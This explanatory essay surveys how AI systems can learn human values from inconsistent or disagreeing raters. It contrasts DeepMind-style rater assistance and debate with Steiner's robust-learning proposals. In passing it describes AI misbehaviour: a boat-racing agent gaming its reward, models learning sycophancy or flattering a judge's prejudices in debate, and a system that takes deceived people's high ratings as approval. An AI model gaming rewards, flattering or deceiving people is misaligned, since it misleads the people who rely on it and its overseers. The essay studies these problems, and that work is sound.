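# Learning Human Values from Inconsistent and Disagreeing People: Improving Judgement or Making the Learning Robust

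## Two ways to learn values from unreliable people

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from their words, choices and feedback. Developers turn to it because writing human values down directly as a machine's goal tends to go wrong, and small errors in the goal can lead to bad results. But people contradict themselves, disagree with each other, and change their answers when a question is reworded. There are broadly two ways to deal with this. One is to improve people's judgement first, through deliberation, training or AI assistance, and then learn from the better answers. The other is to take the answers mostly as they are and try to learn a representation of values that does not depend on incidental details, such as how a question was worded.

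A short exchange beneath a December 2024 blog post sets out the choice unusually clearly. In the post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods of amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people judge AI outputs. In "rater assistance", an AI assistant helps the person rating the outputs by pointing out flaws or taking over parts of the task. In "hybridization", human and AI raters work separately, and the developer uses whichever judgement is likely to be more reliable on each item. The team also argued that people would stay necessary however good AI raters became, because humans are by definition more accurate than machines on questions of human values.

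Charlie Steiner, a researcher on AI alignment, disagreed in the comments. Steiner wrote that the assumption is convenient on easy problems but fails on hard ones, where people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answer when asked about it. Sophie Bridgers replied for the authors that human input could go well beyond quick judgements and draw on experts from varied backgrounds, deliberation, and AI that helps people notice their biases. Steiner summarised this judgement-first route as making people more accurate if they are inaccurate, and thought it a poor main plan. The alternative, the robust-learning route, was to accept that people are inconsistent and disagree, and to look for a notion of human values that still works despite this.

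Both sides accept that humans are the source of information about human values, even where that information is hard to get from them, and neither wants an AI system to make up its own values. They also agree that the evidence is messy, but they differ over what to do with it.

### Learning from comparisons

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe value learning in three steps. Developers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and then optimise the AI system to do well according to that model. If people answered every question reliably, the only uncertainty left would be in the machine learning.

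One could instead train a system to imitate people, but it would at best match what they do. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the more demanding aim of learning a function that captures what humans care about, so that a system pursuing it can do better for them than they could themselves. Mistakes in the learned function then matter a great deal, since a system that searches for the highest-scoring action will also find actions that score highly only because the function is wrong.

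The most familiar version of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads a prompt with two responses from a language model and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response the rater preferred before training.

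AI raters now supply some of the comparisons, but the share they supply for the latest models is not public. Unreliable human judgement is still a problem, because developers use human judgements to train AI raters and to check their work.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

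P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Raters are therefore expected to pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 50 out of 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Only differences matter, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Training starts from the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make them most likely.

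Under this model, the 27 choices of B are due to chance. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to choices from many people means treating the differences between those people as noise around a ranking they all share.

The formula also cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. If A beats B 73 times in 100 and B beats C 73 times in 100, then A is 2 points ahead of C and must beat it about 88 times in 100. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says people's preferences do run in circles when different attributes decide different comparisons. Somebody might pick A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is shorter, and C over A because it is kinder. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains that all random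 utility models, including Bradley-Terry, assume the underlying preferences are coherent and treat any apparent circle as a result of noise.

People can use the formula without believing that values really are numbers on a line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the formula as a local approximation to a complex process. But because this approximation treats every departure from it as chance, it gives a developer no warning when the departures are meaningful.

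### Four things inside the noise

If 100 raters answered once each, the 73-to-27 split from earlier could mean that every rater mildly prefers A and would choose it about three times in four, or that 73 would always choose A and 27 would always choose B. The fitted scores are identical in both cases. At least four different things can produce the 27 votes for B, and only one of them behaves as noise should.

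A random slip happens when someone means to tap the left-hand answer and taps the right-hand one. Different people's slips are independent, so they tend to cancel as answers accumulate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team's later paper, reports a gain of this kind when 475 people checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with five or six ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. The gain should have been bigger if all the errors were slips, because the majority of five independent raters who are each right three times in four is right about 90% of the time. Much of the error was therefore probably shared, with certain sentences misleading most of the people who checked them, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

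A person is inconsistent when they give incompatible answers at different times, or to equivalent questions. A job applicant may want blunt comments on a cover letter on Monday and gentle ones on Friday, and mean it both times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a more extreme case in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The average is about 53. Collecting more ratings would make that average more precise, but would not make it the rater's opinion.

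Inconsistent answers also may not scatter evenly around a middle value. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which raters score how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Adding more raters in the same proportions would leave the average skewed. This result needs careful interpretation, though, because a rater who marks nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to vary and will look consistent for that reason alone.

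People's answers also show framing sensitivity, which means they change with the wording, order or presentation of a question even when its substance stays the same. A shopper might choose mince labelled "90% lean" over identical mince labelled "10% fat". Ghafouri and colleagues paired prompts they judged equivalent and compared the scores that the same rater gave to each. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

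Averaging fails here because the label's wording sways everyone who reads it in the same direction. A developer could average over several wordings too, but somebody must then make a substantive judgement about which wordings are equivalent and how much each should count. Even the equivalence of the two reactor prompts is debatable, since one was about raising reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, and the other was about maximising power output.

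Finally, people disagree. When asking whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one person might prefer a 356-word reply listing things to consider, while another would prefer a 53-word reply saying it depends on taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Diverging Preferences*, a study of two datasets in which several raters judged each comparison. Preferences diverged in about 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other. After examining samples by hand, the researchers concluded that most of this divergence came from individual taste or from prompts with more than one sensible reading, with a smaller part from rater error.

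Collecting more answers measures a disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it, and can even lead to the wrong winner. Suppose six people in ten prefer A by 2 points, four in ten prefer B by 4 points, and a point means the same to all of them. On average, B is ahead by 0.4 points. But if each person votes once, the formula gives A about 54% of the votes, because a single vote reveals very little about how strongly someone feels. Aiyer and Shao, building on earlier work by Gölz and colleagues, start from the problem that with one comparison per person, even an unlimited number of people may not reveal which option has the highest average value.

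These four overlap. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from causes such as inattention or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Some disagreement is about words. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they can clash even when each is consistent and they agree about what matters.

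To tell the four apart, developers must at least ask the same person more than once, and they seldom do. For a January 2024 dataset, the public comparison site LM Arena collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used datasets lack the repeated questions needed for this check.

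### What "accurate" means for values

Steiner and the DeepMind team disagreed partly over the word "accurate". In the fact-checking study, a rating counted as accurate if it matched a reference label from high-quality raters. Values have no obvious equivalent to these labels. Jain and colleagues themselves mention moral reasoning as a field where there may currently be no good way to get reference answers.

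Bridgers dealt with this by separating two senses of accuracy. Empirical accuracy is how well a particular group of people, under particular conditions, expresses its values or applies them in a decision. Time pressure, lack of expertise, poor incentives or a badly chosen question can all reduce it, so people can be empirically inaccurate about their own values. Definitional accuracy is a claim about what "human values" means. A value is a human value only if humans actually hold it, and an AI system's action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" might be a misleading term for this and suggested saying instead that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, which was the part Steiner accepted.

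The concession weakens the judgement-first route only slightly, but it shows how little the definitional claim settles. The claim rules out an action that nobody would endorse, but it doesn't help choose between two answers that people do give, one on Monday and one on Friday. It also depends on the phrase "the best conditions", which somebody has to define. The team's later paper keeps the original wording, that humans are "definitionally more accurate", but applies it to human preferences rather than human values, as the post had done. This is easier to defend for a choice between two replies to a prompt, but it is less clear that it covers what a person would stand by after long thought.

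### Where the routes part

The judgement-first route depends on how much people's stated values really change and whether they have settled values underneath. If most of the changes come from slips and haste, the route has a clear target, but if people make up their answers on the spot, there may be nothing for better judgement to uncover. Improving judgement also requires some view on which of two conflicting answers was the mistake. Steiner suggested that snap judgements and rules of thumb might be part of what people value, not a fault in how they express it.

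The judgement-first route also depends on whether careful thought would lead a person to the same conclusions from any starting point, or to conclusions that depend on which books and arguments they encountered first. AI assistance raises the same worry in practice, since an assistant that helps people see more clearly could also steer them. With either route, designers have to decide what a system should do when people have thought carefully and still disagree.

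The robust-learning route has its own difficulty, which is checking the result. Steiner argued that an AI system good enough at prediction could forecast what a committee of humans would decide and treat the forecast as the committee's feedback, so the committee would never need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the forecast was right.

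## The case for improving human judgement first

The obvious way to answer Bridgers and colleagues' question to Steiner is to compare the forecast with what real people decide, but the comparison is of little use if those people decide badly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving and Askell wrote in 2019 while at OpenAI, makes an early and detailed case for improving people's judgement. It defines human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups.

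On this definition, a rater's first answer can be wrong about the rater's own values. The right answer is the one the rater would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases. Philosophers call the end state of this process reflective equilibrium. Nobody can complete the process, so the practical aim is to get closer to that state. Irving and Askell admit that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people, but they think a right answer still exists in many cases where an unaided person would miss it.

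They describe several reasons why people miss the right answer. People tend to answer direct questions with fast, intuitive thinking, and they favour members of their own group. They also lack knowledge. For example, someone judging whether an injury resulted from medical malpractice may need to know both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more reasoning than a person can do. And sometimes the right answer depends on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Asking earlier players how much the second player should return may reveal the local norm, while asking how much most people return may not.

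These obstacles need different remedies. Slowing down helps a hasty rater but does nothing for one who has never studied medicine.

### Choosing, training and organising raters

The simplest remedy is to choose raters carefully. A developer can compare each candidate's judgements with those of other raters, people who had longer to think, or known experts, and keep the candidates who do well. Irving and Askell would like filters that work without known correct answers, since the most important questions have none, but they warn that a filter can introduce its own bias. A developer who keeps the raters who agree most with everyone else will exclude people with unusual values as well as careless raters.

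Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", and their model is the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Some amateurs in the project predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. Even brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results one or two years later. The comparison is imperfect because forecasters eventually find out whether an event happened, while a rater who decides that blunt feedback is kinder than gentle feedback may never get a result to learn from.

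Pay also matters, because raters who get a fixed sum per item earn more by answering faster. Bridgers and colleagues suggest incentives for deep, reflective thinking instead, but don't specify any. A developer could pay by the hour, or pay extra for answers that raters still stand by a week later, although the second scheme would also reward raters who just remember their first answers.

Groups can judge better than individuals, by voting or by talking. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Talking can help where voting fails, because one member may know something that changes the others' minds. Irving and Askell mention the Delphi technique, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.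 They also cite a data-labelling experiment that paired people who disagreed and let them discuss the item before updating their answers. Bridgers and colleagues would include experts from diverse cultural backgrounds, which is sensible because people with the same background may share a bias without noticing it.

### Help from AI

An AI critic reads another system's output and writes down what seems to be wrong with it. This helps human raters because checking a stated flaw is usually easier than finding one. If the critic reports that a program fails on an empty list, a rater who would not have noticed the problem can test for it in a minute.

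Other forms of assistance take over more of the rater's task. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, and gives its reasoning and a verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried two other forms, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) later adapted. In the first, the model offers its best few answers with a short rationale for each, and the rater chooses. Shi's team offered three, shuffled them and hid the model's confidence, so that raters would be less likely to defer to the answer it was most confident in. In the second, the model divides the task into smaller ones, fills in the parts it is confident about for the rater to check, and leaves the rest to the rater.

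The aim is to help raters decide without deciding for them. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while the DeepMind work was under way, Bridgers (2024) described two ways this can fail. Raters over-trust an assistant when its mistakes lead them to perform worse than they would alone, and they under-trust it when they ignore it even though it is right. Both can happen while average accuracy rises. Much of the design work is therefore about how much of the assistant's own conclusion to show. Jain and colleagues had the most success when they showed raters only search results and quotations. They also cite earlier research that reduced over-reliance by asking people to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice.

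Debate goes further and sets two AI systems against each other. Both get the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so developers can train both by repeated play, much as they train systems to play Go. In a 2018 talk, Askell used the example of choosing a bike. One system recommends a red road bike, and the other recommends a blue bike that costs $100 less. The first points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If the hills matter more to the buyer than $100, the second system can make no true statement that would change the buyer's mind, so it should concede, which leaves the hills as the deciding reason.

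Reasons are useful because they carry over to other questions. Askell notes that once a system has learned that people put necessary medical care before mild entertainment, no one needs to ask whether a family in desperate need of medicine would rather have an entertaining book. This could save many questions, because Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions.

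Debate depends on the hypothesis that the argument a person finds most convincing is also true and useful. Irving and Askell suspect that this holds only for judges above some threshold of ability. Debate improves a judge who dislikes being biased and changes their mind when a debater exposes a bias, but a judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed gets worse, because the systems learn to win by flattering those prejudices. Nobody knows whether most people are above the threshold, and it may differ for each kind of question.

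Hybridisation chooses between the human and AI verdicts without changing any rater's judgement. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on every sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. They used the human verdict when confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% for the AI rater alone to 89.3%.

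It is less obvious how to apply hybridisation to questions of value. A developer needs reference answers to find out where humans do better, and disputed questions of value have none. Jain and colleagues claim that humans are by definition more accurate about human preferences, which would mean sending all such questions to people. Hybridisation would then mainly save human time on factual questions, leaving more for questions about what people want.

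### Testing the judges

In 2019 language models could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people in every role. Two would argue, one of them lying, and a third would judge. The experimenters would need questions whose answers they knew but the judge did not. Each question would also need a believable wrong answer and some facts the judge could check.

They tried this informally in a game where only the debaters, not the judge, could see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters argued about which animal it showed, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by pinning the liar down to claims about smaller and smaller areas, until one pixel was enough to expose the lie. But a judge could also win by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This catches human liars because they struggle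 to invent details quickly, but it would probably not catch an AI system.

Another trial used experts in theoretical computer science as debaters and laypeople as judges. In the first debate, the layperson who was present picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, and so never corrected it. In a second debate, on a different question, a judge could interrupt with questions, and all the judges identified the honest debater. These were a handful of games among colleagues, so they are weak evidence that debate works, but they do show how much can depend on details such as whether the judge may speak.

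Models can now argue fluently, and Jain and colleagues included a simple AI debate among their forms of assistance, so the original reason for using human stand-ins has mostly gone. It is still hard to tell whether someone's judgement has improved on a question of value. Irving and Askell suggest a partial test, which is to add a few steps of debate to decisions like those in a well-known hiring experiment. Researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, identical except that some had white-sounding names and others African American-sounding ones, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name should not matter, so if debate shrinks the gap in reply rates, judgement has improved in at least that respect.

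### Writing a constitution

Bridgers and colleagues illustrate how several of these methods could be combined to write a constitution, a set of principles for an AI system to follow. They did not test this combination.

The process starts with carefully chosen and trained people deliberating on a series of questions. Answering questions about particular points is easier than writing principles from scratch, and discussion should catch some hasty answers. An AI system then turns their answers into a draft constitution and works out how the draft would apply in different scenarios. This makes up for people's limited ability to foresee the consequences of a general rule.

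Suppose the group agrees that an assistant should never pass on what a user tells it in private. The AI drafts this as a rule and shows the group what would happen if a 14-year-old told the assistant they had secretly stopped taking insulin. The group objects that somebody should tell the parents. Such an objection can mean that the AI misread the group or that the group had not thought of an exception. Here the group had not thought of one, so the AI adds an exception for any danger to life.

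The AI can also object, for example by pointing out that the same group earlier said an adult who refuses treatment should keep their privacy, even if they could die. That answer conflicts with the new exception, so the group has to reconsider its reasons. It may decide that the user's age was the deciding factor and limit the exception to children, or it could equally decide that its answer about adults was wrong. This round is meant to correct inconsistency, and the AI only points out the conflict.

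That leaves the decision with people, but the AI still influences it somewhat by choosing which scenarios to show and which contradictions to raise. A group shown a different scenario first might have ended up with a different rule.

Bridgers and colleagues contrast their process with an AI writing its own constitution without input from the people it is supposed to represent. This makes their case look easier than it is. A fairer comparison would be with a system that learned from many ordinary human answers and drafted the constitution from those, since Steiner had not proposed ignoring people.

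### Why improve the answers before learning from them

Improving people's judgement first is slower and more expensive than collecting cheap answers now and cleaning them up later. One argument for doing it anyway is that a model learns its raters' mistakes. Shi and colleagues warn that people judging under time pressure make errors that training then builds into the AI system.

Training can also exaggerate an error. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one sounds more confident and raters choose it 60 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the confident answer scores about 0.4 points higher. Without other constraints, a model trained to get the highest score will give the confident version every time. According to Jain and colleagues, such unreliable feedback risks rewarding behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading claims or sycophancy (telling people what they want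 to hear).

If a bias is known, a learner can try to subtract it afterwards, but it is harder to correct for information the raters lacked. Suppose raters compare two programs, one of which has a security hole they can't see. They choose that program 70 times in 100, and would have chosen it just as often without the hole, so no method can detect the hole from the votes alone, however many there are. Irving and Askell give an extreme case in a footnote, where a debate about a coin flip is useless because the debaters saw the coin and the judge has nothing to check.

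This argument is weaker if the learner has other sources of information. An AI system that can find the security hole by itself doesn't need raters to find it, and it may have learned from other answers that people dislike security holes. But it may not have learned how much these particular people would mind. Someone who knew about the hole might still prefer that program for a weekend project because it runs faster, and a developer could easily miss this without telling the raters about the hole and asking them again.

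The remaining argument is about authority, and it would apply even if a machine could predict people's verdicts perfectly. An accurate opinion poll on the day before an election doesn't put anyone in office. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that people can delegate applying a standard, but the standard's authority still comes from people or institutions. Those who helped write a constitution know what they meant by it and can reject a result that doesn't match. Bridgers and colleagues add that values change over time, so people would have to keep confirming the result. They are wary of what they call AI paternalism, in which everyone assumes that the AI knows best and ignores people who disagree.

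This is a good argument for asking people, but not for improving their judgement first. Voters, for example, don't have to pass a test. The argument even counts against some of the methods above, because the more strictly a developer selects and trains raters, the fewer people can take part.

### Sampura Research and contested verdicts

In 2026 members of DeepMind's alignment and human data teams, including Rishub Jain, left to pursue this work at Sampura Research, a new nonprofit in London. Its job advertisement, *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, describes the aim as building better "judges", meaning humans, AI systems or combinations of the two that evaluate what an AI has done. It plans to build tests for judges, publish a leaderboard, and develop better ways to assist judges and combine humans with AI. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is providing $7 million for the first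 year and has pledged another $4 million. Sampura has budgeted about $1 million a quarter for computing and human data, for a team of fewer than ten. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents the project as a challenge to companies that use AI to oversee AI. The founders accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but they don't want to assume so from the start.

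One commenter on Sampura's announcement asked how Sampura would make "value alignment" measurable. The commenter observed that reasonable people could disagree about the verdicts in Sampura's own examples, which included cultural bias, unsafe interactions with children and dependence on AI companions. Another asked about people who care how a judge reasons, for instance whether it goes by what they say they want or by what they choose. The announcement similarly concedes that even a perfect judge may be checking behaviour against a wrong or incomplete specification.

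The study by Shi and colleagues, which Jain led, does not settle these questions. It found that people could correct many of the AI's errors, but the methods tested achieved little of this possible improvement. The team accepted only datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were correct, which excludes most questions on which thoughtful people disagree. Irving and Askell had recommended starting with questions that have known answers, because researchers cannot otherwise measure success. But a developer then has to trust that people who judge well on those questions will also judge well on questions without known answers, and Irving and Askell list this as something experiments still have to show.

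They expect some disagreements to remain however well people judge. In those cases they want the AI system to choose an action that is reasonable from every side's point of view, or to hold off while people deliberate further. Holding off makes sense for a system about to do something drastic and irreversible. It helps less when a chatbot has to reply to the 14-year-old, because saying nothing to the parents already takes a side.

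## The case for learning values that withstand inconsistency

Improving people's judgement makes most sense if there is a right answer for them to get closer to, and Steiner's case for robust learning starts from the view that there often isn't one. Three years before the exchange with Bridgers and colleagues, Steiner wrote a series of posts on how AI systems could learn human values. The last post, *Goodhart* (2021), concludes that developers should stop looking for people's true values and work out how to learn values without them.

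Steiner doesn't deny that people have values in the everyday sense, such as loving their children or hating queues. But Steiner thinks they lack a single correct utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number for how good it is.

### Values depend on how you model the person

Steiner's examples are "I like dancing" and "I like tasting sugar", which the same person can say. The first treats dancing as a part of the day, like taking the bus or playing computer games, while the second is about a brief sensation, like the feel of sandpaper. Both statements help to predict what the person will do, but they belong to different simplified models of the person's life, and neither model shows how much dancing the person would give up for a taste of sugar.

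An observer who wants a single set of values has to combine these models, and the models don't determine how to do that. The observer must decide what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the person's preferences to situations they have never faced. Steiner thinks that even knowing the exact state of someone's brain would still allow different answers.

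Preferences are still useful for prediction. Steiner compares them to the ideal gas law, a simple formula that predicts the pressure of an ordinary gas well but fails under extreme conditions. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if assuming it helps predict the person across many situations. If somebody chooses two bananas over one at breakfast, in a shop and after hearing an advert against bananas, their preference for two is competent. A preference that flips when they read the same arguments in a different order is much less competent.

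Weighting preferences by how much they predict lets a system deal with inconsistency without first deciding which answer was the mistake. A preference that flips with the wording predicts little, so it gets little weight. The drawback, which Steiner acknowledges, is that a predictable preference may not be important. For example, people may be consistent about whether they like bananas but very confused about whether doctors should resuscitate their dying mother.

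Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that Steiner's argument only shows that true values would be hard to find. Historians may never work out how many people lived in Rome in the year 100, but there was a number. Steiner replied that the argument was mainly aimed at the habit of assuming a utility function and then grading an AI system against it. That doesn't really answer Shimi's objection. The claim about brains would, because if all the facts about a person leave several sets of values open, there is nothing further to discover. But Steiner gives little argument for that claim. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a related result about behaviour, but a brain contains much more information than behaviour does.

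Most of the robust-learning approach needs only the weaker claim, that developers can't find a person's true values. Without finding them, developers can't check a system against them, even if they exist. The stronger claim, that true values don't exist, matters mainly for how cautious the system should be.

### Goodhart's law without true values

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Trainers once rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from their pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The number of pieces was a reasonable measure of cleaning until the dolphins were rewarded for increasing it.

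Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small mathematical example. Suppose that only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter, and that the true value of a situation is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. A planner starts with 3 of each, a total of 6. Beauty is hard to measure, so the planner maximises happiness alone. Happiness rises to about 4.25 but beauty falls to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. Maximising the total would have given about 3.32 of each, or 6.64.

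The result isn't always harmful. If the planner had started with 2 of each, maximising happiness would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25. But a learned model of human values will probably leave something out, and a powerful system could sacrifice whatever is missing to gain a little more of what the model includes. If success means matching someone's true values, which nobody can look up, value learning seems close to hopeless.

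Steiner calls this "Absolute Goodhart" and proposes "Relative Goodhart" instead, which compares one inferred model of a person's values with other reasonable models of the same person. Suppose one model of values for the planner's town counts only happiness and another also counts beauty. They agree about plans that increase both. If a plan increases happiness but reduces beauty to zero, the first model rates it highly and the second doesn't. The system can detect this disagreement and treat it as a warning because it has both models, but it could never compare either with the true values.

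But the warning depends on the models being varied. If every model leaves out beauty, they will all agree while beauty disappears, just as a majority vote fails when most raters share a mistake. Steiner lists making the models diverse enough as one of the unsolved problems.

In simple cases, the two versions of Goodhart's law lead to the same conclusion. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The AI drove in circles collecting power-ups, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Any sensible model of the programmers would include their wish for the boat to finish, so it makes no practical difference whether that wish was a true value.

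The versions differ more when people's own preferences conflict. Neth points out that the mathematics doesn't require a unique utility function, because stretching or shifting the scale changes nothing important. But functions that differ only in scale still rank all situations in the same order, and Steiner doubts that people's values determine even a single ranking.

### A procedure for learning values

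Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* sketches a way to learn values on this basis. It assumes unlimited computing power because Steiner wants to know what the system should do before working out how to do it with less computing power.

The system first builds an enormous number of models that predict the world, some simple and some very detailed. Each includes a hypothesis about what the person values. For example, one model might divide Steiner's day into eating, taking the bus and dancing, and include the hypothesis that Steiner likes dancing. It could then predict that Steiner will eat, catch the bus and go dancing.

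The system scores these models using starting rules, which might reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity. People can also label examples. If someone labels a recording of Steiner dancing as good, models that treat the dancing as something Steiner values score higher. The scoring needs standards besides prediction, because the most accurate model might describe the person's cells or atoms and contain nothing anyone would recognise as a value.

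To choose between plans, the system rates each plan with the high-scoring models and combines the ratings cautiously where they disagree. It also looks for meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences, including which ones should count and how others should infer them. It adjusts the scoring rules slightly to fit these meta-preferences, then repeats the process.

Steiner's example is a smoker whose behaviour is easy to predict by assuming that they want cigarettes, but who wants anyone modelling them to treat the craving as an addiction. Suppose one model counts cigarettes as something the smoker values, and another counts them as an addiction that gets in the way of staying healthy. Both predict the smoker's purchases about equally well, but the first is simpler, so it scores 80 and the second scores 72. The system then finds that the smoker describes the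 habit as an addiction and has asked friends not to share their cigarettes. It adds a rule that takes 15 points off any model that treats a craving the person rejects as one of their values. In the next round, the addiction model scores higher, with 72 points to 65.

The system has used some of what the smoker says and does to interpret the rest, without anyone improving the smoker's judgement or correcting their answers.

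Meta-preferences can be unclear too. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner gives three things it could mean to say that a smoker "wants to quit". The smoker might be willing to take a pill that ended the habit. They might have the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit. Or, if they were training a very capable AI, they might change its code so that it didn't count smoking as a real preference. Someone could talk about quitting for years and still refuse the pill. Steiner sees these as related patterns with no shared essence, so a system has to infer meta-preferences from evidence and deal with conflicts between them, just as it does for other preferences.

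If the procedure worked, developers would need far fewer human ratings. *New year, new research agenda post* suggests that an AI system could learn most of what it needs about people from the data it already uses to learn about the world. The procedure could also help a system avoid manipulating people. A system that assumes people can't be manipulated will take high ratings from people it has deceived as a sign that they like being deceived. To recognise the deception as manipulation, it has to discount some of what people appear to want, using their meta-preferences to decide which parts.

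Existing methods do only some of this. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system works with a person and infers their goals from what they do. It can allow for irrational behaviour, but only if its designers first specify how the person is irrational. A language model can instead imitate what people write about values, but Steiner points out that it might then fail to endorse a plan that would lead to a cure for cancer, because people might not recognise the plan as good.

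### Where the procedure starts

The procedure is circular, because the system needs rules for interpreting people before it can find out how they want to be interpreted. These starting rules can also determine the result. A system that starts by giving much more weight to what people buy than to what they say may treat the smoker's talk of addiction as unimportant, never add the new rule, and conclude that the smoker values cigarettes. A system that starts by giving more weight to what people say could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

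Steiner accepts the circularity and thinks some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable. The designers must even decide to learn the values of humans rather than the "values" of the evolutionary process that produced them. The judgement-first route has a similar problem, since somebody must choose the first raters and decide what to ask them.

But it matters how far the repeated revisions go. Steiner compares them to water flowing downhill. The water might collect in a nearby lake, which represents a slightly more consistent version of the same person. Or it might flow all the way to the ocean, where people who began with very different values end up with the same ones and lose most of what made them who they were. Steiner had no reliable way to ensure the process would stop at the lake. Real people can also change suddenly, which makes it harder to tell whether the revised values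 are still close to the original ones.

### Why the system should be cautious

Suppose a system has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new dish at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. All ten rate a familiar dish at 7. The average rating for the strange dish is 101.8, so a system that uses the average will choose it. The median and the minimum are both 2, so a system that uses either will choose the familiar dish.

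The example is artificial, but a system that searches for the highest rating is likely to find cases like it. This is because models that fit the same evidence tend to agree about situations similar to that evidence but can differ greatly about others.

If one of the ten models were true and the system didn't know which, averaging their ratings would be correct. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning weights each model's rating by the probability that the model is right. With ten equally likely models, the diner would be making an excellent bet, with a one-in-ten chance of a meal 100 times better than a perfect one and just a bad dinner otherwise.

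If there is no true model, the one-tenth can't be treated as a chance of winning something. The ten models are different ways of describing what the same diner wants, and the one-tenth is only the tenth model's share of those descriptions. Nothing the system could learn later would show that 1,000 had been the right rating.

This removes the usual reason for averaging, but it doesn't show that the system should be cautious. Steiner bases the caution on a meta-preference, which is that an AI system should not choose a future because one way of modelling people predicts they will be ecstatic there, when other reasonable ways give no clear answer. Many people would probably agree, but some might prefer to take the risk.

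Philosophers also distinguish not knowing the right answer from there being no determinate right answer. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* considers how someone should choose when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do, and evaluates three kinds of view. His *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* argues that choosing between conflicting values is a case of choosing under indeterminacy. This view is close to Steiner's, but it doesn't imply that a developer should use the median or the minimum.

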